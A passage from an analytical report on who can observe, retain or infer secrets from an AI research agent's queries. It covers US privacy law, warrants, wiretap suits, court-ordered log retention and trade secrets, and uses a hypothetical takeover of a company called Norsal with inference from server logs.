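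Congress wrote the Act's two categories for the technology of the 1980s, and it isn't obvious where an agent's observers belong. The case for including the model host is fairly strong. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that for more than 20 years courts have treated a browser's exchanges with a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end. Courts have also counted search queries as contents. Prompts and a model's answers should therefore count too.

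Pfefferkorn also cites a federal warrant to OpenAI that invoked the Act, but concedes that the official who applied for it may have copied the wording from a template. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) likewise says courts will probably apply the Act to chatbots, but notes that no reported decision has directly addressed the question.

In *Frank v. Gaos*, users sued Google, a search vendor, for passing their search terms to other websites. The case eventually settled, so it didn't decide whether queries are legally protected contents. Colorado Lawyer reads too much into the settlement by interpreting it as recognition that they are, since companies settle for many reasons.

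The Act probably doesn't cover websites. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* explains that the Act does not apply to government access to records held by a party to the communication. When the agent opens the annual report on Norsal's website, Norsal is a party to that communication, so the Act doesn't stop it from showing its log to a bank, a rival bidder or the police. The same is probably true of the company registry when it answers a tool call. A firm that forwards calls to thirty registries looks more like a service that processes data for the public.

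Agents also complicate the consent exception. The sender or recipient of a communication can allow its disclosure, and so can the subscriber to a remote computing service. If the analyst uses a small firm's research product that runs on Anthropic's model, the firm is Anthropic's subscriber. It could arguably allow Anthropic to disclose the conversation without the analyst's consent. This argument is based on the wording of the Act, not on a court ruling.

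The Act's rules on government access are also old. Under some interpretations, the government can obtain content without a warrant once the user has opened it or it is more than 180 days old. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes a warrant requirement for all content and a new definition of "processing services" that would suit AI better.

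### Warrants and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits government searches. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers, people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave an agent's traffic unprotected, because an agent can't look anything up without giving information to companies.

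The Supreme Court has twice refused to apply the doctrine to phone locations. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the government conducts a search when it obtains seven days of location records from a phone company. *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, extended this to two hours of location data held by Google. Police investigating a robbery at a credit union had demanded data about every phone near the building around the time of the crime.

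The government argued that Okello Chatrie had chosen to let Google record his location. The Court answered that people don't give up their privacy by using their phones in ordinary ways. It compared the location history to emails, documents and calendars, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. It also rejected the argument that two hours of data was too little to matter. Justice Alito, dissenting, objected that the ruling blurs the line between *Carpenter* and the third-party doctrine. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court.

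Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, argue that a chat log fits the Court's description of a personal record even better than a location history does. They acknowledge that *Chatrie* is about location, so they also rely on *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court ruling that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over the content of emails.

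Investigators already get warrants for chats. In June 2026, a Manhattan judge refused to cancel one for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud. Under its policy, OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before disclosing users' content. Pfefferkorn notes that xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas.

People who use an agent may have a weaker claim to privacy than people who use a chatbot, because an agent involves more companies. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026) reports on a panel of lawyers who warned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy if someone used layered agents or third-party plug-ins, because so many parties could have access to the data. *Chatrie* came after the panel and makes this argument harder to sustain. But *Chatrie* involved data at one company, while even the small Norsal study involves a model host, a search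 vendor, a tool server and two websites. No court in these cases has ruled on a task split among so many parties.

### Searches for everyone who typed a phrase

With a keyword warrant, the police start from a phrase and ask a search company who searched for it. Owens (2026) notes that the company has to scan all its users' queries to answer. Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes how Google does this:

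1. Google's staff turn the warrant into a text search, for example for a street address, and run it against billions of daily search records.
2. They collect the matches, which often include longer queries that contain the same words.
3. They remove the account identifiers and give the police the queries, times and approximate locations.
4. The police choose the relevant results, and Google identifies those users, sometimes only after a second warrant.

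State courts disagree about whether people have a right to privacy in their searches. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), police used a warrant to ask Google who had searched for the address of a house before a fatal arson there. The Colorado Supreme Court held that this was a search under the state's constitution, but that scanning Google's whole database did not in itself make the warrant too broad. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, a Pennsylvania rape and kidnapping case, people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary internet searches, according to the lead opinion, because they choose to send their words to a company each time they press Enter and could use a library instead.

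It is unsettled whether *Chatrie* applies to keyword searches, according to a Congressional Research Service report updated on September 15, 2026. NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, argues that it should apply both to those searches and to demands to identify everyone who gave a chatbot a certain prompt. The reasoning in *Kurtz* looks weaker after *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about voluntary choice.

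These cases all concern people who typed their own searches. Suppose someone breaks into Norsal's factory, and the police ask a search vendor for everyone who searched for Norsal that week. If the analyst searched through ChatGPT, the vendor's records lead to OpenAI's account, and the police need another warrant to find the analyst. OpenAI's policy requires requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", and a demand for everyone who searched for Norsal would not do that. Pfefferkorn warns that OpenAI seems technically able to answer such a demand anyway.

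An agent also generates its own search queries. The analyst never typed "Prussian white" and may not know that the agent searched for it. This undermines the argument that the user voluntarily gave those words to a search company. It should also make the police more cautious, since a query the model generated as relevant to the task may not reflect what the user had in mind.

### Wiretap claims and the Perplexity class action

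US wiretap laws prohibit outsiders from intercepting the contents of a communication in transit. Federal law usually allows interception if one party consents, while California generally requires everyone's consent. Website visitors have sued under these laws over tracking tags, which can send what visitors read and type to advertising companies.

On March 31, 2026, Perplexity user David Noel brought a claim of this kind against Perplexity, Meta and Google. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026), he alleged that trackers in Perplexity's AI search engine sent Meta and Google complete and partial transcripts of his conversations, even in Incognito mode, and that Perplexity received advertising and analytics benefits in return. He sought at least $5,000 for each violation of California's Invasion of Privacy Act. If the allegations are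 true, two advertising companies that had no part in answering the analyst's question could have read the sentence about €300 million.

Noel withdrew the case on May 1, before any defendant had answered the complaint. He did so "without prejudice", so he can sue again, and no judge has ruled on his allegations. In late June, the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow was still recruiting Perplexity users in *Did Perplexity AI share your private conversations with third parties* (2026), citing a "recently filed lawsuit". That could refer to a new case or to the one Noel had dropped.

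Other rulings suggest that a new case could go either way. In a case about RingCentral, whose AI listens to and transcribes business calls, the judge dismissed the federal wiretap claim because listening was part of the company's ordinary business (Holland & Knight, 2026). A model host that reads prompts in order to answer them could use the same defence. An advertising company that has no role in producing the answer would find that defence harder to use.

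In a suit over trackers on food bank websites, the plaintiffs lost partly because the sites' privacy policies supported a consent defence. According to Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026), courts also expect plaintiffs to show that "highly offensive" information was disclosed. But in January 2026, a federal court in the district where Noel sued allowed claims over tracking that tied people's sensitive browsing to their email addresses.

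*Ambriz v. Google*, a case about Google's AI software for call centres, may matter more to vendors that serve agents. The court let the claim proceed because Google could use callers' words for its own purposes, whether or not it did. By analogy, a search vendor or tool server whose contract lets it use customers' queries to improve its products would be more exposed to a wiretap claim than one whose contract prohibits this.

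None of these cases concerned pages an agent opened by itself. If an agent visits a website with tracking tags, its user never sees the privacy policy, so the website's operator may find it harder to argue that the user consented.

### Internet providers in the United States

American internet providers have more freedom than European ones. In 2016, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules that would have required customers' consent before a provider used or shared their browsing history. Congress repealed the rules the next year, and the FCC may not adopt substantially similar ones without a new law. In January 2025, a federal appeals court held that broadband is an "information service", which exempts providers from the privacy duties of telephone companies.

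Other laws still restrict providers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a provider that deceives its customers or treats them unfairly, and Maine requires providers to get consent before using or selling browsing data. Wiretap law limits when providers can intercept the contents of traffic, and the Stored Communications Act prohibits them from disclosing contents.

With an encrypted connection, however, the provider sees only metadata, which these federal laws protect much less. If the battery maker were American, its provider could generally sell a record that the company's connection had contacted norsal.example, unless the provider had promised not to or a state law prevented it. As in Europe, the rules themselves are the same for an agent's connection and a person's.

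### Court orders and promised deletion

Suppose Norsal sues the battery maker after the deal and wants to see the analyst's conversation. The Stored Communications Act has no exception for subpoenas in civil cases, so if the Act covers OpenAI, Norsal can't subpoena the text from OpenAI. But it can demand the conversation from the battery maker. Colorado Lawyer cites *Flagg v. City of Detroit*, in which a court ordered the city to authorise the release of text messages its pager company had stored. By analogy, a company may have to produce any agent logs it can download or request from a platform, search vendor or tool server.

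At least one judge has blocked a civil subpoena for AI records. In a New York business dispute, Alpha Tech Lending subpoenaed OpenAI for its former president's prompts, uploads and outputs, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*. The judge protected them as legal work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. The company plans to appeal. This protection would not cover the analyst's research, because nobody was preparing for a lawsuit when the agent did it.

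A court can also make a company keep data that it has promised to delete. In May 2025, in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to set aside and keep all model output logs that it would normally have erased, according to Colorado Lawyer. These included temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that it would have to keep billions of conversations that people expected to disappear, but the district judge upheld the order. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. The affected users were not parties to the case, and Wang refused to let one of them intervene.

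OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep at least some of the data it had already saved. Suarez and Mieczkowski note that OpenAI could be required to produce that data.

The court also ordered OpenAI to give the other side 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, so most came from users who had not deleted anything, and OpenAI would have had those chats even without the preservation order. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and a protective order restricts who may read the conversations. But removing the analyst's name and email address would not remove the sentence "We could pay up to €300 million for Norsal."

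These orders are more relevant to an agent's traffic than most of the other rulings, because ChatGPT's logs can include conversations in which it searched the web. A court could make a similar order against a search vendor or a router. A company that promises to delete queries after 30 or 90 days could therefore have to keep them longer under a court order or another legal duty. A promise not to store queries at all is more reliable, because a company can't hand over past queries it never kept.

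### Trade secrets

Besides its contracts, the battery maker can use trade-secret law to protect the €300 million ceiling. That law lets it sue even people it has no contract with, such as a rival bidder who knowingly buys the figure from a thief.

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep secret. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets has a very similar test. The ceiling should meet the first requirement, since Norsal could use it to hold out for a higher price. Some older American law excluded one-off facts such as the amount of a secret bid, and courts in New York still draw on it, but the federal Act has no such exclusion.

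A company can give a secret to a vendor and still pass the second part of the test. Companies routinely share secrets with banks, lawyers and suppliers who have to keep them confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to others who have no obligation to protect it. The vendor's terms are therefore important evidence. Microsoft promises to treat Copilot Studio queries from signed-in users as the customer's confidential information, which would help the battery maker in court. Its case would be weaker if its agent had put the price ceiling in a query to a vendor that promises no confidentiality and may use queries to improve its services.

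Zero data retention reduces the risk of theft and is a sensible precaution to show a judge, but it isn't the same as a duty of confidence. A vendor could delete the text and still be free under its contract to use what it learned.

The closest rulings on AI tools come from other areas of law. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), according to JD Supra, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude about his own case, partly because they were not confidential. A Delaware court has warned litigants that putting confidential documents into an "open" generative AI tool counts as disclosing them to a third party.

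Someone arguing that the battery maker has no trade secret would cite both rulings, but they apply only by analogy, because telling an outsider usually destroys attorney-client privilege, whereas a trade secret can survive if the outsider has agreed to keep it confidential. The Delaware warning about "open" tools also suggests that a court might treat a business account with confidentiality terms differently. Putting the price ceiling into a consumer account without such terms is riskier.

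The searches don't contain the ceiling, but they may reveal that the battery maker is interested in buying Norsal, which can also be a trade secret. Trade-secret law prohibits theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breaches of confidence, but it allows people to draw conclusions from information they obtained lawfully. If Norsal guesses from its own server log that a bid is coming, the battery maker probably has no claim against it. The battery maker would have a better argument if Norsal had planted misleading links to find out why the agent was there, since a judge might consider that misrepresentation.

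## One research task as each observer sees it

If Norsal may lawfully guess from its server log that a bid is coming, whether the battery maker's secret is safe depends on how accurate that guess can be. The same is true of every other company that handles part of the agent's work.

The table describes a setup that exposes a lot of information. The agent runs on the analyst's office computer and calls a model run by an outside host, and the battery maker has its own accounts with the search vendor and the registry.

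| Observer | What reaches it | Can it link the requests? | Can it attribute them? | What may it keep or use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platform and model host | The whole conversation, including the price ceiling | Yes, they arrive as one conversation | Yes, through the customer's account | Depends on the contract; Anthropic keeps conversations with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days (August 2026) |
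| Router, if there is one | The whole conversation | Yes | Yes, through its own customer account | Depends on the router; Ramp's keeps prompts for a year by default |
| Search vendor | Three queries, word for word | Yes, by account and timing | To the battery maker, through the account key | Ranges from no storage to no fixed limit; some vendors may improve their products with queries |
| Registry's tool server | One call asking for Norsal's directors, owners and loans | Only with other calls to the registry | To the battery maker or the analyst, through the access token | Depends on its terms, which may give no storage period |
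| Norsal's website | One page address, the time and the sender's address | Only with other visits to its site | To the battery maker, if it registered the address in its own name | Few limits, except on data about people |
| Patent office's website | One search for Norsal's patents | Only with other visits to its site | As for Norsal's website | Its own rules and data protection law |
| Content delivery network (CDN) | Full requests to every site it serves | Yes, across those sites | As for Norsal's website | Depends on its contracts with the sites |
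| DNS resolver | Domain names and times | Yes, by the sender's address | As for Norsal's website | Cloudflare deletes addresses within 25 hours; others set their own limits |
| Internet provider | Domains, times and amounts of data | Yes | Yes, to the customer who pays for the line | Little without consent in the EU; in the US it can generally sell metadata |
| Battery maker's IT staff | As for the provider, or everything if the firewall decrypts traffic | Yes | Yes, to the analyst's computer | Company rules |
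| VPN company, if there is one | What the provider would otherwise see | Yes | To its own customer | Depends on its policy |

These records support very different conclusions about the purchase:

- The agent platform and the model host can read that the battery maker might pay up to €300 million for Norsal.
- A router can read the same sentence.
- The search vendor can tell that the battery maker is studying Norsal's capacity, debt and patents, which suggests a purchase, a loan or a large supply contract.
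- The registry can tell that the battery maker wants to know who controls Norsal and what it owes.
- Norsal can tell that someone at the battery maker opened its annual report, as a careful customer might.
- The patent office can tell that the battery maker is interested in Norsal's patents, perhaps only because it fears infringing them.
- A CDN that serves both websites can tell that the same visitor looked at Norsal's finances and patents within a minute.
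- The DNS resolver can tell that someone at the battery maker looked up Norsal, the patent office and a company registry in quick succession.
- The internet provider can tell the same, and the size of Norsal's reply suggests that the visitor downloaded the annual report.
- The IT staff can also tell which colleague is doing the research.
- A VPN company can conclude what the internet provider otherwise would.

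With a hosted agent, the internet provider and the battery maker's DNS resolver see only a connection to the platform, and the search vendor and the two websites see the platform's account or address.

### How sure Norsal could be

Suppose one in 1,000 visitors to Norsal's investor page is a would-be buyer, so the odds that a given visitor is a buyer are 1 to 999. Each clue multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often buyers produce the clue than other visitors do. The numbers here are illustrative.

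The first clue is that the visitor opens the terms of Norsal's loans, which buyers do 50 times as often as others. This raises the odds that the visitor is a buyer to 50 to 999, or a probability of about 5%. The probability is still low because buyers are rare, making up only 100 of every 100,000 visitors. If half of those buyers and 1% of the other visitors open the loan terms, Norsal sees 50 buyers and 999 others.

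The second clue is that the request comes from a company in the battery industry, which is 20 times as likely for a buyer. If the two clues are independent, the odds become

(1/999) × 50 × 20 = 1,000/999

or a chance of about 50%.

Multiplying the ratios works only if the first clue doesn't already imply the second. Suppose the second clue is instead that the visitor opens the list of shareholders, which 80% of buyers and 4% of other visitors do, again a ratio of 20. But people who read loan terms tend to read about shareholders too. If 40% of the non-buyers who opened the loan terms also opened the list, compared with 80% of the buyers, the second clue only doubles the odds, and the chance is about 9%.

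The evidence is also weaker when other visitors behave similarly, and agents may make this more common. An agent answering a student's casual question about Norsal might look at its loans even if the student never would. If this made other visitors five times as likely to open the loan terms, the ratio for that clue would fall from 50 to 10. Combined with the battery-industry address, the clue would then give a chance of about 17%.

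If Norsal had publicly put itself up for sale and one visitor in 50 was a would-be buyer, the loan terms alone would raise the chance to about 51%. A site that probes its visitors, as in Liang and colleagues' SNOOP attack, could collect stronger clues than an ordinary log contains.

### What investors' downloads reveal

Records of real research give some idea of how large these ratios are. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, runs a public database of company filings called EDGAR. According to the SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015), the public can download logs of visits to EDGAR from January 2003 to June 2017 and from May 2020 to June 2025.

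In the older logs, the SEC replaced the last of the four numbers in each visitor's network address with a three-character code. It used the same code for the same number in every file, so researchers could still link one visitor's downloads over many years. They could also attribute the downloads to a company if it owned all the addresses that shared the first three numbers. The newer logs leave out the addresses, so outsiders can't use them to repeat these studies.

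Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020), in *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment*, used registry records to match addresses to 579 US-listed companies. They then counted how often each company downloaded each rival's filings between 2004 and 2015. Most of the 252,370 counts, each covering one pair of companies in one year, were zero.

Downloads rose before takeovers, especially in the last three months. They peaked in the month of the announcement, at five to six times their level 7 to 12 months earlier. Part of that peak probably came after the news was public, too late to help a spy.

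Downloads in one year also predicted takeovers in the next. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 4.6 downloads, was associated with 55% to 61% higher odds that the company would buy the rival. But such purchases were rare, so for an average pair the increase raises the chance only from about 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 1,600. If the same relationship holds for heavy users, 23 extra downloads would multiply the odds by about ten and raise the chance to roughly 1 in 250. Even a factor of ten is much weaker evidence than the ratio of 50 in the example.

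Downloads still distinguished merging pairs of companies from other pairs better than any other variable Bernard and colleagues used, including size, profitability and the similarity of the companies' products. In a random choice of one pair that merged and one that didn't, the merging pair has more downloads about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also found that before buying a private business, companies read about its publicly traded rivals. So if the battery maker researches other battery suppliers as decoys, it may hide which one it wants to buy, but not that it may want to buy one.

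*Shining a Light in a Dark Corner* (Flugum, Lee and Souther, 2023) studied activist investors, who buy a stake in a company to change how it is run. An activist who passed 5% ownership had ten days to disclose it. The study looked for investment firms that downloaded the target's filings in that period after downloading none for at least 50 days. An IP address counted as suspicious only if it did this before two or more campaigns by the same activist.

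Suspicious addresses appeared in 90 of 1,286 campaigns. The same search turned up 36 suspicious cases when run on dates a year earlier, and 15 when run on similar companies that no activist had targeted. If coincidences were equally common in the real data, they would explain between a sixth and two-fifths of the 90 cases. Coincidence probably doesn't explain all 90, because trading in the targets' shares was unusually high in the real cases but not in the two comparisons.

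The activists may have tipped off these firms, or the firms may have been good at spotting campaigns. Either way, their downloads showed that they expected something. But when Flugum and colleagues searched the logs, they already knew which companies the activists had targeted. Someone watching the logs live would have had to pick out the same addresses from many others whose sudden downloads were harmless. On average, about 38 addresses downloaded a target's main filings during the gap.

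An investor's research habits can also reveal its longer-term interests. *IQ from IP* (Chen, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) studied fund companies that downloaded reports of company insiders' share trades. A fund company that had downloaded a report on a particular firm's insiders in one quarter was 41.3 percentage points more likely to do so again in the next. When fund companies bought shares after an insider purchase they had looked up, those shares beat their other purchases by about 12% a year. An observer would need to know about both the download and the fund's trade to get the same return, so the result doesn't show that downloads alone are worth that much.

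Even download totals that don't name the users may hint at a coming takeover. In a dissertation on EDGAR traffic, Xiaoyu Wang found that companies whose filings were downloaded more were more likely to become takeover targets later. Someone who saw only the totals for Norsal might therefore buy its shares before a bid without knowing who the bidder is.

An agent's research differs from these downloads in several ways:

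- The studies relied on addresses that companies had registered in their own names. A hosted agent uses the platform's addresses, which many customers share.
- Flugum and colleagues removed addresses with more than 50 requests a day because they might belong to robots. A busy agent could easily exceed that number.
- A person who spends an hour reading filings is probably interested in the company. An agent can open the same filings because of a passing question.
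- EDGAR's log covers thousands of companies, so it shows which one a visitor prefers. Norsal's log covers only Norsal.
- EDGAR's log records which document someone downloaded. A search vendor also receives the agent's words, which can say much more about the reason.

The studies therefore support the general claim that research reveals plans, but they can't show how accurately anyone could infer an agent's plans. Their main sample also leaves out most suppliers and customers, so their findings may not apply to a battery maker buying a cell supplier. Bernard and colleagues note that companies tend to watch the traffic to their own investor pages, so a rival that wants to stay hidden may prefer to read the filings on EDGAR. The battery maker's agent could likewise get Norsal's annual report from a public archive, if there is one.

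### When one company holds several positions

So far each observer has worked alone, but some companies occupy several rows of the table:

| Position | Google | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Its own search engine, also available to agents | A service that passes agents' searches to other vendors |
| DNS resolver | Google Public DNS | 1.1.1.1 |
| Supplier to websites | Google Tag Manager | Content delivery and bot detection |
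| Supplier to AI users or companies | Gemini models and cloud computing | Traffic delivery for OpenAI (April 2025) |

A company can combine its records by matching network addresses and times. Suppose one company resolves norsal.example for the battery maker, delivers Norsal's website and handles the agent's searches. It can connect a search about Norsal's debt with a visit to the annual report seconds later. If the search came with an account key, the company also knows who made the visit, even if the network address alone wouldn't have revealed it.

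An extra record doesn't always add much evidence. Almost every visit to Norsal's website starts with a lookup of its domain, so the lookup adds hardly anything to the record of the visit. The search about debt adds more, because most visitors to the annual report never search for that.

In *Our ongoing commitment to privacy for the 1.1.1.1 public DNS resolver* (April 1, 2026), Cloudflare commits not to combine information from DNS queries with other Cloudflare or outside data in any way that can identify "individual end users". Its *1.1.1.1 Mobile Application Privacy Policy* contains nearly the same promise.

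The wording protects the analyst better than the battery maker, since a company isn't obviously an individual end user. But Cloudflare deletes the senders' addresses within 25 hours, so after that it should have little left to match. The separation depends on policy rather than separate equipment. According to Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 Examination Report*, the same routers at the edge of its network handle the resolver and various other services.

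Google makes a similar promise in *Your Privacy*, the privacy page for its public resolver. It doesn't connect personal information in the resolver's logs with a person's use of other Google services, except to deal with security and abuse, and it doesn't use that information to target ads. This promise also covers only personal information, which may not include a company's network address.

Both promises cover only the resolver. Cloudflare's doesn't prevent it from combining its content delivery records with those of its search service, and Google's doesn't prevent it from combining searches with data from tracking tags. Only other contracts or the law could limit this. For example, Google's July 2026 terms for search grounding describe the logs as not associated with any customer, which should make them hard to match. But under its general privacy policy, Google stores ordinary users'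 activity with their account, or with an identifier for the browser, app or device if they are signed out. These identifiers make records easy to link.

The battery maker can avoid much of this by using different companies for its searches and DNS lookups, but it can't choose who delivers Norsal's website.

### Does reading give away the purpose?

The agent in the Norsal study only reads. It doesn't send an offer or change anything, and none of the six messages contains the price. The argument that such research still gives away its purpose has five premises:

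1. The agent's queries depend on the purpose.
2. The queries reach an observer.
3. The observer can link them and attribute them.
4. The observer can interpret them.
5. The observer may use what it learns.

The main objection to the first premise is that different purposes can produce the same queries. A bank, a journalist and a would-be buyer may all ask about Norsal's debt. Jeong and colleagues found that the user can also make the purpose harder to infer by adding decoys or visiting fewer sites. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because the premise requires only that some queries are more common for one purpose than for another. Queries that together cover debt, ownership, capacity and patents are more typical of a buyer than of a journalist.

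A company can try to make the second premise false by running its own model and searching downloaded copies of its sources, but some sources go out of date too quickly or aren't available in bulk.

Shared accounts and addresses are the best reason to doubt the third premise, because they hide who sent a hosted agent, even from an observer that recognises the agent. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found that typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguish seven browsing agents from people and from each other. Their classifier detected all seven, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. But those agents were booking flights, shopping and using a forum, whereas an agent that only downloads an annual report doesn't type or scroll.

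But some observers need less than the premise assumes. An investor who learns that somebody is preparing a bid for Norsal can profit without knowing who the bidder is.

The low base rate of buyers is an objection to the fourth premise, but observers don't have to be certain before they act. Even a clue that is 50 times as common among buyers as among other visitors leaves a 95% chance that the visitor isn't a buyer. Norsal could still prepare for a bid on the other 5%, because asking its bank for advice costs little compared with selling too cheaply. Interpreting the clues also takes little effort now that a language model can do it.

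The fifth premise is false for many observers, at least on paper. Business contracts often restrict what a host or vendor may do with queries, and European law restricts internet providers. These rules don't stop thieves, and they may not stop a lawful recipient from publishing its records. The SEC published EDGAR's logs for years with only part of each IP address hidden, and Flugum and colleagues used a method from Chen and colleagues to recover the hidden part.

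All five premises can hold for Norsal's website if a local agent visits from the battery maker's own address. Norsal can then recognise the visitor and faces few limits on using what it learns, though one visit to an annual report is weak evidence. The premises can also hold for an American internet provider, which knows its customer and can generally sell the list of domains the customer visits. A European provider has nearly the same information but faces stricter limits on using it.

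For a search vendor that the battery maker pays directly, the first four premises hold, and the fifth depends on the contract. Permission to improve a search product allows the vendor to keep and study the queries, though it is narrower than permission to look for takeover plans. The registry is in a similar position, but it receives only one call and so has less to interpret.

If the analyst uses a hosted agent, the search vendor and both websites normally can't tell who is behind the searches and visits, and the internet provider never receives the queries in a form it can read. The platform and the model host don't need to infer anything, because the analyst has told them the purpose and the price.
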